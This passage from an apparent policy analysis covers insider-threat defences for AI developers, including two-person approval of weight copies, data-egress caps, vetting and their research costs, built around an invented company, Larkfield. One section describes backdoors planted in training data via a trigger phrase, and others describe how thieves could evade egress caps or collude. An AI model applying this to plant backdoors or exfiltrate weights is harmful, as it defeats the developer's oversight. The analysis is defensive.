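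Applying the draft's rule on Red Zones would increase the number of custodians at Larkfield from 60 to 750, the two figures in the table. That would raise the chance of having two disloyal custodians about a hundredfold.

The draft also lets someone below SenL-5 act as the second approver. If Larkfield used its 190 SenL-4 engineers as second approvers, the chance of having a disloyal custodian and at least one other disloyal approver would be about 1.1%. If both approvers had to be custodians, the chance of having a disloyal pair would be 0.17%. Larkfield should require both approvers to be custodians.

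Two thieves in the same pool of approvers may not know about each other. If the pool has 1,000 people and the system picks approvers at random, a thief has a 1 in 999 chance of drawing the other thief, and an honest approver may report a strange request. If he can choose his own approver, he only needs to find his accomplice once. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder.

The assumption of independence matters more than any of these details. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one custodian needs a second, and the first can tell it which colleagues are in debt or unhappy. If a disloyal custodian had a 10% chance of bringing in another, the chance of two disloyal custodians in the pool of 20 would be about 0.2%, ten times the figure in the table. Two friends might also decide together that the public should have the weights. Such cooperation is a realistic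 concern, since prosecutors in the San Jose case accuse three engineers of conspiring to steal trade secrets.

A company can make joint recruitment harder by pairing people from different teams, who are less likely to be close friends. This works less well with a small pool, because 20 custodians will probably all know one another well.

An intruder who controls two accounts could also approve his own requests without help from a disloyal employee. Approvers should therefore have to use a physical security key or be present in a guarded room.

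### What laboratories and the internet's key holders do

Pathogen laboratories use monitoring and two-person rules less than one might expect. The federal select agent regulations don't require a second person in the room or cameras, even for Tier 1 agents. The panels that rejected a nuclear-style program for biology also opposed video monitoring, partly because they feared losing good scientists.

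The Defense Department's 2016 instruction leaves the use of cameras to each laboratory's risk assessment. Tier 1 laboratories must have three physical barriers around the agent, and cameras do not count because they can record an entry but can't prevent one. A trained person can count as a barrier, but only if guarding is that person's sole task at the time, so a colleague doing her own experiment at the next bench would not count.

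The instruction's sections on access control and storage do not require two people either. Except in emergencies, the military services need approval from an assistant secretary of defense to impose stricter security rules than the instruction's. An Army laboratory that wanted a general two-person rule would probably need that approval.

There are good practical arguments against a two-person rule in a laboratory. The second person has to be trained and approved, could become infected, and may be unable to tell which of two identical tubes a colleague pocketed. Experiments often need attention at odd hours, and a small research group may have only two or three qualified people. Even so, the commercial laboratory in the anthrax case had two people present whenever staff worked late. Laboratories could avoid most of the burden by applying the rule only to opening the freezer and working at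 night.

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the organization that coordinates internet names, operates the internet's root signing key and depends much more on requiring several people. The domain name system looks up the number of the right computer for a web address. Digital signatures can show that the answer is genuine, and they ultimately depend on the root key. Anyone who had the secret part of that key could help forge answers for almost any address.

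No single person can use the key. It stays inside tamper-resistant devices in safes at two sites in the United States, and PTI normally uses it about four times a year, at ceremonies that anyone can watch online. Each site has seven volunteers from several countries, known as crypto officers, and at least three of them must take part to activate a device. Other people open the safes, lead the ceremony and act as witnesses.

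PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) does not require any of these people to have a government clearance. They must pass a check of criminal history, professional references and financial records at least every five years, as far as their country's law allows. PTI normally considers rejecting someone with a serious conviction, but rejection is not automatic. The outside volunteers also sign a declaration that nobody has investigated them for fraud or similar dishonesty in the past 15 years. In some respects, the SL5 draft would ask more of a sales assistant, who would fill in its disclosure form every 18 months.

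PTI can accept this because one bad crypto officer can achieve nothing without several others. Still, it warns that neglecting personnel security would jeopardize multi-person control.

AI developers can copy only part of this arrangement, because PTI needs its key a few times a year, while a developer's computers use the weights continuously. A developer could hold a ceremony for rare acts, such as exporting a full copy of the weights or replacing the software that enforces approvals. It could not stream the ceremony online if confidential systems were in view, but it could bring in an outside witness.

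### A cap on outgoing data

The draft also requires hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. A model's weights are very large files and its answers are small, so a slow connection can carry the answers but would take a long time to carry the weights, even if nobody noticed the theft.

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them takes about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second and under 6 hours at 100 megabytes a second. If ordinary traffic uses 90% of the slower connection, a thief needs about 231 days unless he crowds out that traffic, which people would notice.

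The slower cap, 1 megabyte a second, would still allow about 200 answers a second, since a 750-word answer takes up about 5 kilobytes as plain text. A popular public service might need to send 20,000 a second from one site, which would take up the full 100 megabytes a second. A thief could finish the theft overnight under a cap that high.

Caps therefore work best for models that a company uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a company otherwise needs other controls. They suggest reducing the outgoing data by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and sending summaries instead of full results. They have not yet set specific limits, which would depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

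A thief could also shrink the file. Engineers routinely store weights at lower numerical precision, which can reduce a file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. At 1 megabyte a second, copying it would take about 6 days instead of 23. A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest version worth stealing.

The cap only slows a theft, so someone has to look for one while the copying is under way. With a monthly log review like the Defense Department's, a thief could start a 23-day copy just after one review and finish before the next. Checking the total outgoing data every day would be much better, because a steady stream to an unfamiliar destination should stand out within a day or two.

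Developers have made some progress. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data on its network, although not yet with the dedicated hardware that a higher security level requires. Someone who took over the network's controls might be able to lift the limit.

Transfers too large for the cap have to leave on encrypted drives. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the company must guard the drives and their keys as closely as the enclave. These transfers are rare, so a formal procedure involving several people makes sense for them. The cap does not protect small secrets. A cryptographic key is a few dozen bytes, and a description of a new training method may fit on a page.

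### What gets past these limits

The second person can start approving requests out of habit. An approver who handles 30 requests a day will see about 7,000 honest ones in a year and may never see a dishonest one. After a few months she may approve them without reading them, especially if the requester is a friend in a hurry. The company can reduce the number of requests by approving routine jobs once in advance, so that people review only the unusual ones.

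Larkfield can also test its approvers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples in training data to check that the filters still catch them. Larkfield could likewise send its custodians fake requests with something wrong in them, such as an unfamiliar destination. If the custodians stopped 70 of 100, Larkfield would know they catch roughly 70% of requests of that kind. Employers have no comparable figure for vetting.

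Emergencies create pressure to skip the two-person rule. A training run may fail at three in the morning when only one custodian is awake. NIST advises organizations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety requires immediate action. But if the rule has an emergency exception, a thief could cause an emergency to use it. The best solution is to let any custodian stop things alone, by shutting down a system, cutting a connection or suspending an account, but always require two to copy weights.

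A custodian might also approve a request because someone is threatening her. The Defense Department's laboratories must give staff a way to signal secretly that something is wrong. An AI developer could give each approver a second code that appears to work normally but alerts security and holds the transfer.

Ideas are much harder to control than files. RAND pointed out that an engineer can remember a model's architecture. He may also remember which training methods worked, and no log records what he says outside work. The draft would have custodians accept restrictions after they leave, but California law generally does not let employers stop former staff from joining a competitor. A company can divide knowledge among teams so that no one knows everything. Banerjee and Aarne suggest this for the filters that remove malicious training data, but warn that it reduces productivity and concentrates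 power in the few people who still see the whole.

An insider could sabotage a model without taking anything out, by adding harmful examples to its training data so that the finished model misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain phrase. This is known as a backdoor. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The data used in the final stages of training is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to change it. Companies may also check this data less carefully than data from the public internet.

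Banerjee and Aarne recommend that two or more people approve changes to training data and the release of new models. They also want someone independent to confirm that the released model is the approved one, which a company can do by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. This would catch an insider who swapped in a different model, but it would not help if the approved model was already corrupt, because the fingerprints would match. Verification during training is much harder, since the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

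A second reviewer may not recognize sabotage even when looking for it. In another study that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI model reviewing examples was told exactly how the attack worked but still failed to filter out the harmful ones. Sabotage can also be hard to recognize in ordinary code, because a skilled programmer can disguise a deliberate flaw as a mistake. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could leak data by combining several operations that are each properly authorized. The company therefore needs to check what the whole sequence does as well as approve each step.

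Most of these limits do not cover work outside the guarded rooms. The draft's protected network has no outside connections, so nobody could reach the weights from home. But staff would still have ordinary laptops, telephones and meeting rooms, and a company cannot watch most of what they do after work. In the OpenAI case, the alleged target was conversation in an executive conference room, which a data cap on the weights would not have protected. Closer monitoring also affects staff, and state law may restrict it.

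AI agents with staff-level access need controls that vetting cannot provide. Thiergart and colleagues leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions of their draft.

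## What do these measures cost research?

Pathogen laboratories have worked under federal access rules for more than twenty years, so most measurements of how such rules burden research come from biology. AI developers have published almost nothing on how vetting or monitoring affects their research. Some of the biological evidence applies to them, but neither field has good measurements of the burdens that may matter most to an AI company.

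### Fewer papers for each dollar

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for damage to research from the two laws behind the FBI check. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010), they compared American research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, counting the papers, the people and institutions that wrote them, and the research money awarded. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a cause of hospital infections that the laws do not regulate. They excluded publications such as review articles, which don't require work with a pathogen, and separated research on live, virulent organisms from the rest.

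*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), a review by a CDC scientist, gives the average number of papers per million dollars of funding. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

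Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so regulation was not the only cause of the increase. After allowing for that general rise, the cost of a paper went up about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Most of the other harms that scientists had predicted did not appear. The number of papers, authors and new authors grew after 2002, and more institutions took part. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that scientists did not leave the field in large numbers, that access to it did not come under the control of a few institutions, and that the Army collaborated more. But authors entered and left the regulated fields faster than the control field. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who moved on after finishing their degrees.

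The number of papers American scientists wrote with foreign colleagues rose for Ebola and fell for anthrax. The decline was in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, which access rules would have affected least directly. Foreign partners may therefore have become wary of the whole subject, or something else may have changed.

The study cannot show how much of the extra cost came from checking people. Dias and colleagues could not match each grant to the papers it paid for. Morse notes that they also did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or universities that made scientists charge more of their own salaries to grants. A sudden increase in funding could also lower the average by itself, because a new laboratory spends money for years before it publishes much.

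The laws also required far more than staff screening. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the scientists the team interviewed complained mostly about paperwork and said that research money went to guards, cameras and walls. Getting samples could take longer than getting people approved. Wilkie, in *Today's World*, describes a $3 million Pentagon-funded study of anthrax infection whose leader waited nearly three years for the strain she needed.

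The clearest figure on personnel comes from Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, who told Grant that she waited about a month for access to a top-containment laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months for access even to the less dangerous laboratory where they trained. Delays at universities were probably shorter, because Hensley's staff went through the Army's stricter program. The study was also done too early to measure the Tier 1 suitability assessments.

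### Laboratories that gave up their agents

In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues asked a limited number of researchers, safety staff, public health officials and companies about the newer rules. They did not try to estimate how common each reported problem was.

The institutions consulted could still hire skilled people, but the FBI check delayed new researchers' work. It took one to a few months for American citizens and could take much longer for foreigners, whose records are harder to obtain. Until they were approved, new researchers could do little or nothing with select agents. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay them during the wait. One large veterinary laboratory decided not to register, partly because it often employed the spouses of foreign students as technicians.

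Several public health and veterinary laboratories gave up Tier 1 agents or left the select agent program. They tested many kinds of sample in open, shared rooms, so they would have had to enroll nearly all their staff in personnel reliability programs. Universities could often rearrange their rooms so that fewer people needed access, and many did. Some stopped or sharply reduced visits by outside scientists, and lost training and collaborations as a result. Laboratories also left because of the expense of physical security, since maintaining alarms and barriers cost about as much as installing them.

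None of the people Berger and colleagues consulted had seen a researcher drop out to avoid the suitability program, although some staff resented its intrusiveness. The earlier study also found no mass departure. Both studies would have missed people who never applied.

The select agent program has shrunk. According to Morse, it had more than 400 registered facilities and more than 13,000 approved people at the end of 2012. At the end of 2024 it had 230 facilities and 8,902 approved people. The Tier 1 requirements took effect during those years, but the government also changed other rules and the list of agents, and the two counts may have been made differently. The decline is consistent with what the laboratories said, but it doesn't prove that personnel checks caused it.

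AI developers can learn from these accounts that waiting for a check costs more than the check itself. Background checks and suitability assessments for Tier 1 staff can cost over $2,000 a person. At Alfozan's salary of $385,000 a year, or about $1,500 per working day, $2,000 is less than a day and a half of pay. Three idle months would cost about $96,000, though a new AI engineer can do other work while waiting.

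The public health laboratories could not separate sensitive work from the rest. An AI developer that kept its weights on the same systems as everything else would have a similar problem, and would have to vet almost everyone or accept that unvetted people could reach the weights.

### Researchers from abroad

As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a Georgetown University research group cited in Just Security. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a restriction on foreign nationals would affect a smaller share.

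Such a restriction affected Anthropic's staff in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The company could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the restriction on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access.

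Public accounts do not include how many employees lost access or what work stopped, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much those eighteen days set back research. But the restriction was poorly targeted as a defense against insiders, because a Canadian researcher on a work visa would have lost access while Ding and Alfozan, as permanent residents, would have kept theirs.

Licensing would be slow, because employees must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Exceptions for nationals of partner countries do not cover China, the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad. If a model's answers count as military technical data, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests that developers could keep those employees out of weapons-related tests and let them use the models for other work.

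The effect on recruitment could outlast the restriction. The June settlement covered only those two models, and the technology news site The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether. A researcher choosing between a job in San Francisco and one in London or Beijing might reasonably wonder whether another letter would stop his work.

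The best evidence on how scrutiny affects foreign-born scientists comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage. Several of its cases accused university scientists of hiding ties to China, not of stealing anything, and some failed. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

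In 2023, Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those surveyed, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Scientists who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, and many people who think about leaving never do. But Xie and colleagues also found that departures of Chinese-born scientists had risen after the China Initiative began.

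Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) examined publications and found that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists' foreign ties in 2018, American life scientists who had worked with partners in China became less productive than those who had worked with partners in other countries. Some of that loss may reflect collaborations that ended, as some officials intended.

An AI developer's vetting interview is much less frightening than a criminal investigation, and it comes before the person takes the sensitive job. Still, staff will notice if only their Chinese-born colleagues must answer questions about their parents. Developers can limit the harm by asking everyone with the same access the same questions and telling them what kinds of answers would count against them.

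### Staff who avoid treatment

Employers want to know when someone with access to dangerous materials or systems has a mental health crisis, but people who expect to lose their jobs for seeking treatment have a reason to hide it. The National Academies committee on select agents warned in 2009 that reporting one's own problems must not be "career-ending", and noted that industry normally returns people to safety-sensitive jobs after treatment. The committee had heard scientists' fears but did not know how many avoided care, and there still seems to be no count for laboratories or AI companies.

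American pilots need a medical certificate to fly. William Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 of them, and about 56 percent said they had avoided health care for fear of losing the certificate. About 27 percent said they had withheld or misrepresented information on a medical questionnaire. The survey covered physical as well as mental health, and pilots with a grievance about the rules may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true rate of withholding or misrepresentation were half as large, it would be too high for an employer to rely on a medical form, as the Army did with Ivins.

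The Germanwings crash of 2015 showed how dangerous this can be. Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot, deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps and killed all 150 people on board. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, but he hid this from the airline, and French investigators thought that fear of losing his career helped explain why. The airline would have found out if it had had access to his medical records. But if airlines read every pilot's records, a pilot in his condition might never see a doctor, and the airline would then find no record of his illness.

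People often overestimate the risk that psychological treatment poses to their careers. The Pentagon agency that handles most security clearances reported that about 97,000 of its cases between 2012 and 2020 involved psychological issues, and that it denied or revoked 62 clearances for psychological reasons alone. An AI developer could publish similar totals for its custodians if the group were large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

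A developer has little reason to collect treatment records from most of its staff. Federal disability law generally forbids employers to ask about medical conditions before a job offer, and a diagnosis is a poor predictor of theft. For the few custodians, a yes or no from an independent clinician would be enough. The developer could also let any custodian give up access for a month at full pay without explaining why. That costs little if other work is available, and it lets someone in trouble step back instead of saying nothing and keeping access.

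### Staff who keep concerns to themselves

An employee who collects evidence of a safety failure can look like someone stealing information. He opens documents outside his usual work, copies some, criticizes management and perhaps contacts someone outside the company. Monitoring that catches thieves will also flag whistleblowers, and colleagues who know this may decide not to report safety problems.

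Leopold Aschenbrenner's case at OpenAI shows how security and dissent can be hard to separate. According to Reuters' sources, as reported by NDTV, he gave some board members his 2023 memo on Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", after that year's hack of the company's internal chat. OpenAI says the hacker reached only channels open to the whole company.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said that managers were angry that he had gone to the board, that the personnel department gave him a formal warning, and that someone there called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. The stated reason for his dismissal was a leak. Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive from a document about preparing for advanced AI and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He also said the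 company told him it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

OpenAI told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the hack and informed the board before he joined.

It is unclear from the public record why he lost his job. A company can reasonably investigate an employee for sending an internal document to outsiders, especially if it has been accused of guarding its secrets badly. But Reuters' sources said that some other staff who raised security concerns came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Their accounts make it more likely that his warning had substance, but they do not show that the company punished him for it.

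The dispute over the word "racist" matters too. A memo with that title could easily make Chinese-born colleagues feel accused. But a company has to be able to discuss espionage by a particular government, or its staff will not report approaches from that government. A memo about which systems an intelligence service could reach, and how to block that access, is easier to discuss than one about whom to suspect.

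Other employees have complained about legal threats. In May 2024 OpenAI released former staff from agreements that barred them from criticizing the company. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking developers for an anonymous way to report risks and a promise not to retaliate. These complaints concern contracts and dismissals, so they are only indirect evidence that monitoring silences people.

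California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel for certain safety reports. The channel is not anonymous if the insider threat team can see who opened the page, so Larkfield, the invented developer, should run it on an outside service and exclude it from the company's monitoring. Larkfield should also require a board member's approval before investigators search the records of anyone who has raised a safety concern. A ban on such searches would let a thief protect himself by filing a complaint.

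### Work that colleagues cannot see

AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss unfinished work freely. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract staff and because it can lead to breakthroughs. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

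The Manhattan Project faced the same problem. General Leslie Groves, its military head, wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to allow regular meetings where scientists with the right clearance could discuss the whole bomb design.

Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later described young technicians who ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what they were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they finished nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. This is Feynman's own recollection, and the technicians had also invented better methods, though they did so after learning why the work mattered.

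Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the security checks, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He might have learned less under Groves's rules than he did with this openness, although he worked on the central design problem and would have known a great deal anyway.

Restrictions on sharing could easily cost an AI developer more than vetting does. Suppose Larkfield has 500 researchers who each cost $385,000 a year, and hiding projects from one another makes them 5% slower. The company loses the equivalent of 25 researchers, or about $9.6 million a year. Its vetting program, with six investigators, would probably cost less. The 5% is invented, and a developer would struggle to measure the real figure, because nobody records the ideas researchers would have had if they had read a colleague's notes.

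Few researchers need to copy weight files, so restricting access to them would do little harm to research. But research notes are useful because many people read them. Larkfield could restrict the small number of results that would save a competitor months of work and leave the rest open to researchers. It could also keep executive visits and customer contracts off the general chat system, since they contribute nothing to research.

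### The case for paying the price

A single incident can cost far more than years of precautions. The National Academies cite an estimate that the anthrax letters, which killed five people, did more than $1 billion of direct economic damage. Suppose that losing a frontier model would cost Larkfield $1 billion and that its personnel program costs $5 million a year. The program would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a theft by half a percentage point. This calculation leaves out harm to the public from the stolen model, which could be much larger than Larkfield's loss. However, nobody can currently measure how much the program reduces the chance of a theft.

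Good security can also keep research going. After the contractor in Maryland damaged a protective suit, the government stopped research at the whole laboratory. Scientists mostly accept the need for rules. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the regulations. These are opinions, and people who had left the field because of the rules were probably less likely to answer. The survey still suggests that scientists resent paperwork and delay more than being checked.

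Some advocates want tighter checks on foreign nationals in particular. One is Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI. According to Mint, she said a foreign employee could do damage without taking a model, by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are. The Alfozan allegations are close to what she describes.

Research on espionage gives her argument some support. The analysis of American spies that the National Academies committee cited on money also looked at foreign ties. Among spies caught since 1990, 35 percent were naturalized citizens, compared with about 20 percent of those caught earlier, and 58 percent had relatives or close friends abroad. The groups were small. The figures show that foreign ties can matter, but they provide no evidence about foreign nationals because the spies were all American citizens.

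Such ties are still a poor reason to exclude people, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 AI researchers have close ties abroad, that these ties make a person five times as likely to be disloyal, and that 1 researcher in 1,000 is disloyal on average. Someone with foreign ties then has about a 1 in 760 chance of being disloyal. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove about 92% of the expected disloyal insiders and 70% of the researchers. If the company instead gave only 60 researchers, chosen without regard to their origins, access to the weights, it would remove 94% of the risk to the weights and keep all its researchers.

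Ties abroad are therefore worth asking about when choosing those 60 custodians, but they are a bad reason to refuse anyone a job. Kremer's point about confidential plans still holds, because a short list of custodians does not protect what researchers say in meetings. Barring foreign nationals would do serious harm to research and would not stop a citizen from recording those meetings.

### Which measures are worth it

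The table ranks measures for an AI developer from best to worst value. The ranking is a judgment based on the invented figures for Larkfield and the cases above.

| Measure | Protection | Cost to research | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove access to weights that staff do not use | High | Very low | Arithmetic, if logs show who needs access |
| Require two custodians to approve any copying of weights | High against a lone insider | About 25 hours a year for 50 requests | Arithmetic, if approvers read the requests |
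| Review the logs of staff who resign, the same day | Moderate | Very low | The xAI complaint and the Google case |
| Let staff report threats or give up access without penalty | Unknown, perhaps high for coerced staff | Low | Judgment |
| Interview custodians and review their foreign contacts | Moderate | Some hours per person, and delay | Judgment, with some evidence from spy cases |
| Collect long disclosure forms from the whole company | Low | Several investigators, and some resentment | Judgment |
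| Hide most research from most researchers | Moderate for ideas, low for weights | Possibly very high | Anecdotes |
| Bar foreign nationals from frontier models | Uncertain, since it misses citizens and permanent residents | Very high | Arithmetic on assumed risks |

The top two rankings are the least likely to change, because those measures work without anyone judging character and hardly slow researchers who never copy weights. The order in the middle of the table depends on what a company fears. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to plant an employee should move the interviews up, while one whose main advantage is an unpublished training method should accept more secrecy between teams, even though that slows the work.

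Some measures popular with regulators would rank low in either field because they count what is easy to count. In 2009 the Army institute where Ivins had worked found 9,220 samples that its inventory records did not list. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*, microbiologist Paul Keim says that counting organisms that reproduce "creates a false sense of security". Counting model weight files would be just as useless, because they can be copied.

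AI developers could replace much of this guesswork with measurements. Larkfield could introduce a new restriction in half of its research teams three months before the other half, then compare how long similar tasks took, how many people asked for exceptions, and how many raised safety concerns. Dias and colleagues had to use an unrelated bacterium as their control because Congress had imposed the rules on every laboratory at once, but a company can choose its control group in advance.
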